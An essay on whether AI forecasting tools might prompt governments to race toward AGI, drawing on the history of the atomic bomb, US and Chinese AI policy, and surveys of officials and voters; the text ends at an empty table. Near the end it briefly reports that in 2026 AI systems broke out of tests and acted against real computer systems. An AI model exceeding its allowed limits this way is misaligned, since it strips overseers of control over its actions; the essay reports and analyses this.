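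So one published number did alert governments. It is harder to say how long silence would have delayed them. Only two groups were doing the experiment in early 1939, and it took ingenuity and a strong radioactive source. But between June 1939 and February 1940, scientists in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all concluded, without publishing, that a reactor would work if they could find a suitable material to slow the neutrons down. They had the published neutron results to start from. Still, all four countries took this next step within nine months of one another, which suggests that a successful pact in April would have delayed governments by months rather than years.

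### Which news made governments act

After Szilard failed to keep the secret from Germany, he helped to tell the United States. In the summer of 1939 he and Albert Einstein prepared a letter warning President Roosevelt of extremely powerful new bombs, and in October Roosevelt set up a committee, which did almost nothing. When Szilard asked it to organise secrecy in April 1940, an admiral observing the meeting suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Although the warning came from the most famous scientist in the world, it had brought serious American effort forward by rather little, as a defender of the inevitability reply would predict.

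A calculation had much more effect. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes what followed. The British government asked six physicists, known as the MAUD committee, to check the argument. They reported in July 1941 that about 25 pounds would be enough and that a bomb might take two or three years. Churchill decided on that basis to build one. Roosevelt heard the findings in October and told his advisers to explore the idea.

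At that point nobody had a working reactor, let alone a bomb. Two governments committed themselves because good analysis had shown them the weapon was practical. An epistemic tool that assessed the feasibility of AGI would produce the same kind of analysis, so this episode is strong evidence against the claim that better reasoning hardly affects when governments act.

The MAUD report also reached Moscow in October 1941, through a spy, but it had no effect. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap because the material was too good. Stalin approved a project to investigate the bomb in September 1942, but it grew slowly and employed perhaps a thousand people in early 1945. Two weeks after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working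 on it in one way or another.

Something similar happened with the hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists recommended developing it in the summer of 1949, but Beria was busy with the first atomic test and did nothing. When President Truman announced an American hydrogen bomb programme at the start of 1950, Beria immediately asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them within the month. Holloway sees a strong element of imitation in Soviet decisions, in which "they have this" led directly to "we must have this". This suggests that a rival's visible progress can do much more than a correct report to make a suspicious government act.

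### What secrecy bought

American physicists finally stopped publishing on fission in the summer of 1940, when Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send sensitive papers to a committee first. The government took no part. But the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new work on nuclear physics, and correctly inferred that there was a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet one.

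It is unclear whether Flerov's letter, often used to show that secrecy defeats itself, would have made a difference without the British documents that spies had supplied, according to The New York Review of Books's 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. The review adds that Flerov had already failed to persuade his colleagues and government officials. More than a year before him, Maslov (1941) had urged military work on atomic energy in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, relying mostly on research published abroad. The open literature had been enough to convince Maslov, but the government remained unconvinced.

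Secrecy kept the main British conclusion from Moscow for about three months, from July to October 1941. Suspicion and the German invasion then delayed even a small Soviet project for another eleven months, and nearly four years passed before Stalin ordered an all-out effort. Most of the delay came from the Soviet government's failure to believe or use the intelligence it had.

Secrecy held against Germany. Holloway says the Germans never obtained the MAUD report. Werner Heisenberg, their leading theorist, was a prisoner in England when he heard about Hiroshima. He doubted at first that it was an atomic bomb, and he was unclear about how much material one would need. Germany had some of the best physicists in the world, but more than six years after the discovery of fission in Berlin, they still hadn't grasped how practical the weapon was.

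It isn't clear how much of this was due to secrecy. Weart thought that withholding one measurement might have changed the course of the war. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's group found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite could be used to build a reactor. German scientists reached the opposite conclusion and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) disputes the usual account, in which an experimental blunder led the Germans to reject graphite. German graphite contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons, than any that Fermi's group considered, so it was impractical. The Americans could make theirs from unusually pure petroleum coke. Fermi's figure might still have prompted the Germans to look for purer graphite, but they would have needed a source of it. They also decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb, and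 nobody knows whether better information would have changed that.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Szilard needed only a handful of laboratories to keep quiet about their fission research, and he very nearly succeeded. A similar pact on AI would have to cover thousands of researchers, as well as companies whose income depends on advertising what their systems can do. Officials anywhere can also spend an afternoon trying a commercial AI system, whereas in 1941 there was no atomic bomb to test. Governments will therefore probably notice AI's everyday usefulness far sooner than they noticed that a bomb was feasible.

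In another respect, AI's strategic value may be harder to judge than the atomic bomb's. Once a government knew that a few kilograms of uranium could destroy a city, it knew most of what mattered about the bomb's military value. No single number is as informative about AI, because whether it would give its owner a lasting advantage depends on how quickly rivals can copy it, how far it can speed up its own improvement, and how well armies can use it. Informed people disagree about all three.

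AI may also never have an equivalent of Hiroshima. If systems improve steadily, governments may get used to each advance and never face one event that forces a decision. Or the first unmistakable demonstration of AI's strategic value might come from a system so powerful that its owner has already won and it is too late for anyone else to start racing. In either case, an early and accurate forecast could cause a race between governments that would not otherwise have happened, and the reply would fail completely. Neither seems the most likely future, given how public AI development now is.

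### Inevitable, but too early

Even if every important government will eventually see what AI could do, as the reply claims, the critic can still object to the tools. It may matter a great deal when governments see it, and hastening something inevitable can still do harm.

An example with invented numbers shows how much it could matter when governments recognize AI's strategic value. Suppose AGI needs ten more years of work at the present pace, and a race between governments would double that pace. If governments start racing in four years, the remaining six years of work take three, and AGI arrives in year 7. If better reasoning makes them start one year earlier, the remaining seven years of work take three and a half, and AGI arrives in year 6.5. In general, if racing multiplies the pace by r, recognition d years earlier brings AGI forward by d × (1 − 1/r) years. For one year of earlier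 recognition, this is two months if r is 1.2 and nine months if r is 4.

Given the spending figures, r may be fairly low. Companies are already buying chips and building data centres on an enormous scale, and public money would compete for the same chips, electricity and engineers. A low r supports the reply, but governments could make development more dangerous without making it much faster, for example by classifying it so that outside researchers can't examine it, or by exempting it from safety rules.

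Whether half a year matters depends on what people would do with it. In the example, suppose researchers will have reliable methods for controlling AGI at year 6.75. The methods then arrive three months before AGI with the later race, and three months after it with the earlier race. If the methods will be ready in year 5, or not until year 12, the half year doesn't affect whether they arrive in time. Nobody knows the real dates, so it is sensible to treat a delay as a small improvement in the odds that the methods arrive in time.

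Extra time matters more when a race would interrupt work already under way. Two governments halfway through negotiating inspections may finish if they have another year, but the talks may collapse if one of them decides before then that it can win. They are like the farmers who needed to sign before they heard the forecast. A year can also matter because of an unrelated deadline. If the MAUD committee had reported a year later and the American project had slipped by as much, the first bomb would have been ready in the summer of 1946, by which time the Second World War would probably have ended.

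A delay is worth much less if nobody uses the time, or if useful safety research can't begin until there are more advanced systems to study. Some of the delay may also be lost once the race begins, because a government that starts later can buy better chips and copy better methods. And if the dangers of AI become clear along with its strategic value, earlier recognition might also bring forward spending on safety.

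The objection from timing therefore doesn't show that the tools do harm, but it means that a defender who says "they would have found out anyway" must also say roughly when, and what the world would have done with the extra time. In 2026, governments would probably have found out about the everyday economic and military uses of AI within months, so the reply is a good one for those uses. They might take years longer to come to believe that AGI would bring lasting dominance, and the MAUD report is a reason not to assume that the gap would be short.

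### What would show the reply to be false

Government records could help test the claim that better reasoning makes little difference, though many will be secret for decades. If a government greatly increased its AI programme soon after receiving a new analysis, when no rival had announced anything and no striking product had appeared, the analysis would be the most likely cause. A few such cases would refute the claim. The claim would look much stronger if large increases nearly always followed a rival's announcement or a public demonstration, as Stalin's did.

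A trial would give an answer sooner. Researchers could recruit a few hundred officials, give half of them a good forecasting tool, and ask everyone every few months how much power they expect AI to confer, by when, and how much their country should spend to get it. If the officials without the tool soon gave the same answers as those with it, because they had all read the same news, the reply would be right, and the delay would show how much sooner the tool had led officials to recognize AI's value. The reply would be wrong if the two groups' answers still differed widely after two years. Researchers should also ask whether the officials believe the tool, since Beria had an accurate report on the atomic bomb in 1941 and thought it was a trick.

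## Do the actors who matter already know?

If the main governments and companies already understand what AI could do for them, it doesn't matter how long they would have taken to work it out. The founder of PauseAI relied on this thought when he said it was too late to keep AI's power quiet. But "they already know" could mean several things, because an actor can accept any of these four claims and reject the others:

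- AI matters to economies and armed forces.
- AGI could shift the balance of power between states.
- AGI may come within years rather than decades.
- Advanced AI may escape human control.

A minister who accepts only that AI matters will subsidise data centres and buy drones. She would bet the country's future on building AGI first only if she also thought it would shift the balance of power and might come soon. If she thought it might escape control as well, she would have a reason to hesitate.

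Some of these are beliefs rather than knowledge. James Fearon, writing in RAND's collection, doubts that AGI would let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. If he is right, even a country with an enormous economic and military lead couldn't safely invade such a rival, and a government that expected total dominance from AGI would be mistaken. That government might decide not to race if it reasoned better. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so fear alone that a rival is close to a disarming first strike could provoke an attack.

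### The companies

The heads of the leading American developers talk as though they accept all four claims. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). In early 2026, Altman called AGI "a near-term thing" and Amodei predicted something equivalent within 12 to 24 months, as the writer Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026).

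Such statements also help to attract investors and fend off regulation. OpenAI, for example, has argued that copyright rules would hurt the United States in a race with China. But the amounts these companies spend suggest they believe much of what they say. They also admit that their systems may misbehave. In December 2026 six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House they would announce controls to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

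These companies would therefore learn little from an epistemic tool about the strategic value of AI. They might learn from it how close their rivals are, which is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but that is a separate worry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the only real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. If so, the actors most involved in the race have the least to learn about why they might want to win it.

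### Washington

American officials often talk about winning an AI race. President Trump's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, has "Winning the Race" in its title, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the plan's three pillars as faster innovation, more infrastructure and leadership in AI diplomacy. Someone who had never heard of AGI could support all three. In a June 2026 executive order (Federal Register, 2026), Trump wrote of enhancing "global AI dominance".

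Export controls are better evidence of what officials believe, because they cost American chipmakers sales. Between 2022 and 2025 the United States imposed sweeping limits on China's access to advanced chips. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes journalists who, after speaking privately with President Biden's senior officials, wrote that the officials calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI. This shows that the officials strongly believed AI matters to national power. But a government could believe that without expecting AGI soon, since ordinary AI can already help armies find targets and break into networks.

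Congress's advisory commission on China was more explicit, recommending in 2024 a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission took AGI seriously and drew the conclusion the critic fears. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is more modest. Trump compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to combine government supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research, and the order can't fund it.

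By late 2026, official vocabulary had become a poor guide to what officials meant. In September Trump announced that AI's new name was "Super Intelligence", and a week later he ordered federal agencies to use it. IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'* reports that the order kept the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so an official who writes about superintelligence may mean a chatbot.

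The US government's view of the dangers is easier to tell. Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, puts the budget of the government's centre for AI standards at $10 million, less than a top company might pay one senior researcher. The June order asks developers to let the government see advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The scheme is voluntary and mostly about cyberattacks. The Justice Department's new AI task force likewise focuses on foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Trump does not share the fear that AI could escape control and says nobody can hold back its development, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reports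 in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

The government may soon learn more from its own tests than from any outside tool. Under the June order, the National Security Agency will use a secret benchmark to decide which new models count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. This supports the reply on the question of AI's abilities. But a test of what a model can do now is much weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive or what it would do to the balance of power.

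### The dispute over China's aims

Specialists agree that China's leaders consider AI important, but disagree about how they view AGI. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The AI Plus initiative aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services. Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing in DigiChina's collection, counts 52 mentions of AI in the Five-Year Plan that China's legislature passed in March 2026, compared with six in the previous plan. The defence publisher Janes reports that the new plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous weapons.

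The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI in the American sense, or merely general-purpose AI, a system that can do many different tasks. When China's Politburo used the term in 2023, the *People's Daily* followed with an article that contrasted it with specialised AI and described it as being at an early stage. China's 2026 five-year plan encourages people to "explore" paths towards it. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. On LessWrong, the post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the subject gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages, and infers that the plan's drafters probably don't understand what AGI would mean. A commenter there replied that the phrase has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017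 and is better translated as "general-purpose".

Costigan also prefers that translation. She notes that the government's 2026 work report omits the term, and concludes that Beijing regards it as a goal for later years. Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks the modest reading has become harder to defend because the new plan mentions general-purpose models separately. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything.

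Spending is better evidence than translation. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* staged a debate in early 2025 between a believer and a sceptic about whether China was racing to AGI, and judged that the sceptic had the stronger case. The sceptic pointed out that a much-advertised national AI project had spent only $300 million across dozens of small research projects. A later government funding round named AGI as a focus, but its projects were to build data centres with 1,024 chips each, about one percent of the size of a 100,000-chip American cluster. The Bank of China promised a trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, but that money was for the whole AI industry, including robots and new materials.

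Those figures are nearly two years old. The 2026 plan does mention very large computing clusters, but only as something to explore, according to Paul Triolo in DigiChina's collection. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, thinks Chinese firms are competing to make AI cheap, get people using it, and build it into machines, while American firms spend heavily in pursuit of AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) takes much the same view.

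Some Chinese companies do say they want AGI. DeepSeek's founder calls it "our destination", and Alibaba's chief executive calls it his company's ultimate goal. They may not mean the same thing by AGI as Altman does. Chinese developers generally define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

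Qian describes the route that many Chinese scientists expect to take to AGI. A model learns from text, images and sound, and learns to predict how the physical world will respond to an action. Engineers then put it in a robot and train it on the results of the robot's actions. Each cycle takes longer than it would if software were improving other software, the route American companies favour. But Qian warns against taking comfort from this. MiniMax, a Chinese company that its peers consider purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai claimed that its system had found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither mentioned "recursive self-improvement", the usual American name for AI that improves itself without human help, although the laboratory called its system a "self-evolving closed loop".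 Companies automate their research because it is useful, whatever they or their government think about AGI.

### The late convert

China's leaders are therefore the hardest case for the reply. They know that AI matters, but there is little public evidence that they expect AGI to arrive soon and upset the balance of power, which is the belief the critic doesn't want to spread. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has expressed relief that China does not seem AGI-pilled. He worries about what would happen if that changed, because a country that starts late has to do more to catch up. Qian quotes his remark as an example of a view that used to be common among people who follow the competition.

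How much it would matter if China's government became convinced about AGI depends on what is holding China back. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate blames American export controls and says China would build huge clusters if it had the chips. The sceptic replies that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough in principle for several clusters of 100,000, but nobody was convinced enough about AGI to bring them together. If the sceptic is right, a newly convinced government could concentrate those chips and speed up its best laboratories fairly quickly, but if the believer is right, a change of mind would make less difference until China could make or buy more chips. Both could be partly right. Kendra Schaefer reports in DigiChina's collection that Beijing is now trying to pool the country's computing power to waste less of it.

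China's leaders have had plenty of chances to hear the case for AGI. American executives make it in public every few weeks, and in April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor with ambitious views about AGI, briefed the Politburo with Xi Jinping chairing. An epistemic tool would mostly repeat what they have already heard, but they might find it more believable. An executive who predicts AGI next year is usually raising money, whereas a forecasting system with a good public record has nothing to sell them. Beria's mistake in 1941 was to distrust an accurate report. A tool that people had good reason to trust is meant to prevent such mistakes, but the critic's complaint is that it could also convince China's leaders of the case for AGI.

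### If governments are already speeding AI up

A commenter on an AI safety forum has offered a way to rescue the reply, arguing that governments don't need to believe in AGI because their belief in ordinary AI already leads them to do most of what someone trying to hasten AGI would want. Recent American policy fits this description well. Ferguson recounts that the administration has asked Congress to speed up permits for data centres and power plants, to create no new AI regulator, and to stop states from regulating AI development.

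Seth Herd doubted that deeper belief would change so little. He thought that teaching governments about the risks of AGI would probably slow things down, but could also speed things up if governments decided to build AGI first and be careful later. The phrase "most accelerating steps" also leaves out some large ones. A government that was sure AGI would decide the balance of power might take over the leading companies, fund development on a wartime scale, or attack a rival's data centres.

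A government that already knows something about AI can still change course when it learns more, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a crash programme costs $100 billion and is worth $1 trillion to the government if AGI is possible within five years, and nothing otherwise. The programme is worth its cost if the government puts the chance of AGI above 10 percent. A forecast that raises the government's estimate from 2 to 8 percent changes nothing, but one that raises it from 8 to 12 percent could start the programme. A government that already puts the chance at 40 percent won't act differently if it learns that the true figure is 60. The reply is correct about that government, but outsiders don't know how many governments are like it.

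Some of what governments think they know is also false, and correcting it could calm them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their haste on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress, and cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress in AI. An American official who believes China is racing to AGI, when it is mainly trying to put AI into factories, feels pressure to hurry that the facts don't justify.

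### Whose reasoning improves

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly*, an essay on how AI could improve or damage epistemics, distinguishes between raising the floor (improving everyone's reasoning) and raising the ceiling (improving the very clearest thinking). The essay leaves others to work out when each one matters. The distinction helps here because better reasoning has the most effect on people who are furthest from the truth.

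Improving the best thinking about AGI may not be safe, even though the people who think most clearly about it probably work in or near the big developers and already know how powerful it could be. The MAUD committee was a handful of excellent physicists, and its work moved two governments to act. Better thinking by these people can produce a new and persuasive answer to an open question, such as whether a short lead in AGI would last. That answer could be yes or no, but it matters little until someone in power listens.

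Improving basic understanding of AI has different effects in the United States and China. The US government already talks about dominance but shows little sign of worrying about loss of control, so an accurate account of both should mostly make it more cautious. It might also learn that China isn't racing to AGI. The Chinese government might be most surprised to read in the same account that AGI could be close and decisive. Better understanding could therefore make the United States calmer and China more anxious. This is speculative because it depends on public evidence about what both governments believe, but it is a more specific worry than the general claim that understanding AI leads to racing.

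Little is known about how well other states understand AI. Ferguson notes that Britain has a government institute for AI safety and the European Union has an AI law but only one AI company of any size. Few of them could build AGI, but some make things that developers need. If the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, became convinced that AGI was near, it might ration them. A reader of ChinaTalk's debate wondered whether some country that nobody is watching would accelerate progress because it was less dogmatic about AI's future. There is too little evidence to say whether either is likely.

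### Would a better-informed public hold leaders back?

A defender of epistemic tools can also argue from the same facts that informing the public can't start a race. If leaders already see AI's strategic value and the public doesn't, the people able to start a race have nothing to learn, and informing the public can only add voters and legislators who may object to one. This argument is a reconstruction, and it works best for the United States.

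American opinion leans towards restraint. In polls Ferguson cites, two-thirds of Americans are concerned about AI's rapid development and 76 percent think it needs regulation. Among Trump voters, 60 percent are worried and almost 80 percent want more regulation. In 2025 local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion. By June 2026 state legislatures had taken up about 370 AI measures that year, nearly a third of them from Republican-led chambers.

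None of this shows that understanding causes restraint. People who oppose a data centre may be thinking of their electricity bills, and those who want regulation may be thinking of their jobs or their children. Ferguson can't tell whether the public is paranoid or prescient, since it has turned against AI before feeling most of its effects. The legislators' concerns seem fairly narrow too. The House Republican Policy Committee's (2026) summary of the June order warns that AI models can find unknown software flaws and carry out complex cyber operations with little human help, a real danger but one well short of loss of control.

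The public can also demand a race. Americans who heard Sputnik's signal in 1957 didn't ask their government to slow down. Leading the Future, a campaign group that has raised more than $125 million, argues that AI rules would let China gain "global AI superiority". A voter who learned only that AGI might be decisive could find this argument persuasive. Voters also don't always get what they want. The administration kept its review of new models voluntary even though most of its own supporters wanted more regulation.

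Public pressure may also restrain some countries more than others. Chinese citizens have fewer ways than Americans to stop their government from doing something. If public pressure slowed only the United States, American developers would have more time for safety work but a smaller lead, and closer races are more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Beijing does restrain its companies when it wants to. In 2023 Baidu had to wait months for the government to finish its rules before it could release a chatbot to everyone. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that China, in its position paper on global AI governance, warns against any framework that might contain its progress.

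Wider understanding therefore probably adds some restraint in the United States, provided people learn about loss of control as well as dominance. Counting on the same effect elsewhere would be a mistake. The table gives a rough judgement, based on public evidence, of what each group appears to believe, with "gap" where there is too little evidence.

| Actor | AI matters to economies and armies | AGI could shift the balance of power | AGI may come soon | AI may escape control |
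|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US developers | Yes | Yes | Yes, though they profit from saying so | Yes |
| Chinese developers | Yes | Gap | Mixed; several want AGI, mostly as a long-term goal | Gap |
| US administration | Yes | Partly; it talks of AI dominance more than AGI | Gap | Partly; it worries about hacking, but Trump rejects the wider fear |
| China's leadership | Yes | Disputed | Little sign of it | Gap; it regulates AI, but its view of this risk is unclear |
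| Other states | Probably | Gap | Gap | Gap, apart from Britain's safety institute |
| US legislators | Yes | Some; their China commission urged a race to AGI | Gap | Partly, as a cyber risk |
| US public | Probably | Gap | Gap | Many are worried, but the polls don't show whether about this |

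## If the value is obvious anyway, what can better reasoning still change?

The replies that governments already know AI's value, or soon will, also weaken the case for epistemic tools. If powerful people will learn the important facts about AI whatever anyone does, they will presumably learn about its dangers too, so the tools would do little good as well as little harm.

This objection is a reconstruction, though Finnveden reasons similarly in his essay for Forethought when he advises against projects that companies have huge incentives to pursue anyway. His advice is about improving AI systems, but it seems to apply equally to telling governments what they will soon learn from the news.

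The replies are also hard to reconcile with his estimate that well-calibrated beliefs would more than halve the risk of takeover. Better beliefs could reduce the risk that much only if powerful people would otherwise stay wrong for a long time. To defend both the replies and the estimate, an advocate has to show that some facts about AI become known much more slowly than others.

### Why the danger might stay hidden for longer

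AI's value shows up in working products, and people who notice it early make money. The risk of losing control of AI has to be inferred from tests and arguments. Much of that risk lies in the future, and a company that admits to it may lose sales or attract regulators. If governments will learn about the value anyway but may not learn about the danger, better reasoning should improve their understanding of the danger more than their understanding of the value.

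Finnveden doesn't use this argument to answer the critic, but several of his observations support it. Success in building technology is easier to measure than success in predicting its effects on the world, and it often depends on problems that people can describe with precise mathematics. Predicting those effects requires combining messy evidence from many fields and correcting for political bias. He also thinks self-serving incentives distort what people believe today, and he doesn't expect those incentives to disappear.

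According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts disagree about loss of control because they disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. Sales figures can't settle these questions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for most of the components of loss of control. It treats this as a baseline for monitoring, not an upper limit on the risk, and warns that overestimating the risk could distract regulators from more immediate harms. An honest summary of this evidence might leave a worried minister less worried, so a tool can improve people's knowledge of the danger without making them more cautious.

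Admitting that AI is dangerous in general does a company little harm, and may even advertise how powerful its products are. The heads of the leading American developers admit it in public, and in August 2026 more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at such companies signed an open letter warning that AI might advance beyond people's ability to control it. Admitting that a particular system isn't safe to release does a company much more harm. Finnveden expects people to welcome a new way of finding the truth while they think it will support their existing beliefs, but perhaps to oppose it once they learn that it won't. A company might similarly abandon a forecasting system the first time its forecasts gave a reason not to go ahead with a profitable launch.

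A harder problem for the advocate is that people also have to infer the belief the critic fears most, that AGI would bring lasting dominance. The main difference is that many people gain from spreading this belief, such as executives raising money and officials asking for larger budgets, so they will promote it even without epistemic tools.

The tools may also be least reliable about the danger, where people need them most, because long-range forecasts are hard to check. Finnveden suggests training a capable model only on material from before some past date, perhaps 30 years ago, and asking it about events since then. Researchers could then see which kinds of reasoning work over long periods. He warns that old web pages are surprisingly hard to date and that later edits can give away the answers. Until someone makes this method work, there is little reason to assume that a tool will correct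 beliefs about the danger as well as it corrects beliefs about the value.

### What officials and experts believe

If the danger is harder to see than the value, surveys should find broad agreement that AI matters but much less about whether people can control it. Answers from American security officials fit this. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 practitioners and experts, 87 percent of whom had worked for the US government. Only 2 percent saw no significant opportunity for AI to make the armed forces more effective. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 15 to 75 percent. They split evenly, at 39 percent each, on whether there would be reliable warning signs before AGI.

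The median respondent thought there was a one in three chance that AI would escape human control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, misreports this as 33 percent of respondents expecting it to happen. Many respondents probably weren't imagining the end of civilisation, since only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050.

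These answers don't support Finnveden's view that powerful people underestimate the danger. One in three is a high probability for something so serious, and better reasoning might well lower it. The respondents were more worried that their colleagues underestimated the pace of AI progress, and almost all who commented on this agreed. If they are right, many American officials still have a lot to learn about how powerful AI is becoming, which weakens the reply that the actors who matter already know.

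The respondents also thought the government couldn't act on what it knew, because it had no agreed threshold or procedure for turning a warning sign into a decision and relied on companies whose claims it couldn't check. Of the 56 people who estimated the risk of catastrophe and also gave a limit on how much risk society should accept, 45 percent put the risk above their limit, and another 16 percent put the two in the same range. Yet the Pentagon judged in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

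It is therefore also fair to say that these officials already know about the danger. A tool that only told them AI could escape control would add little. They would get far more use from one that could check a company's claims about a new system, or help them agree beforehand on what would make them stop.

The sample may not represent officials in general. The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that this probably attracted people who already thought AI was important. The survey probably missed officials who rarely think about AI, whose minds a good tool might change the most. The work was also supported by the Future of Life Institute, which has published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI.

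Surveys of specialists show a similar gap but are harder to compare. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed a panel of experts on European AI governance about the next two decades. Thirty-six percent expected AI's impact on society to be transformative, while 18 percent expected its risks to be extreme. Several said they worried more about near- or medium-term harms than about human extinction.

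*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports much more alarming figures, but it counts a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of them a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if things carried on as they were. The five risks they considered most severe included weapons, false information and the concentration of power, but none was called loss of control.

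Estimates of the danger also depend on who answers. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent, and a mean of 16.2 percent, to the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5 percent before it began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which attributes much of the difference to the kind of people who chose to attend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts also give substantially different answers when a question is phrased differently. The averages are therefore poor evidence that any group underestimates the danger. It is safer to conclude that informed people disagree far more about the danger than about whether AI is useful.

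### The public, before and after the incidents

In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early March 2026, 57 percent thought AI's harms outweighed its benefits and 34 percent thought the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026). But these results don't show how powerful voters think AI is, since someone can easily consider it both powerful and bad.

Many voters also say they believe in the danger but don't treat it as a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Those who thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI either didn't quite mean it or couldn't see what to do about it. A tool that only repeated that extinction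 was possible would make little difference in either case.

In July and August 2026, several developers disclosed that AI systems had broken out of tests and acted against real computer systems. If people had doubted the danger because they couldn't see it, these disclosures should have led more of them to believe in it.

There is no clear sign that it did. In June, 84 percent of 1,007 likely voters agreed that Congress should make sure somebody addresses the risk of losing control of AI, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Respondents agreed or disagreed with a statement, a format that tends to inflate agreement. In October, about 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The questions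 and samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but four-fifths of voters seem to have wanted control before the incidents, which left little room for the figure to rise.

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll that did repeat a question. Of the 1,277 adults in the poll, which ended on 20 September, 39 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August. If the August sample was about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. The first incidents were also already public by August, so that month's poll doesn't measure opinion before them.

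The incidents may have changed priorities more than beliefs. In the same poll, 73 percent thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 percent chose staying ahead. In the October poll, slightly fewer than half considered competing with China highly important. But without earlier answers to the same questions, we can't tell whether the incidents caused these priorities. Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on a September poll.

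Officials' views may have moved further since the survey of the 111, which closed on 15 July, just before the news broke. Tkeshelashvili is sure that the incidents would have influenced the results. Her team could check by asking the same people the same questions again. If the incidents have made officials take the danger seriously, they have less left to learn from the tools. But an incident that people stopped shows only that AI systems can exceed their limits. Officials must still infer whether a future system could do so irreversibly.

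### When the tools do more good than harm

A simple formula shows how much better the tools must be at prompting caution than at prompting a race. Let v be the added chance that actors act on AI's value because of the tools, and c the catastrophe risk this adds, in percentage points. Let r be the added chance that they act on the danger, and b the risk this removes. The expected change in risk is then

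v × c − r × b

and the tools do good overall if r × b exceeds v × c. All the numbers in this table are invented, with c, b and the last three columns in percentage points.

| Case | v | c | r | b | Risk added | Risk removed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
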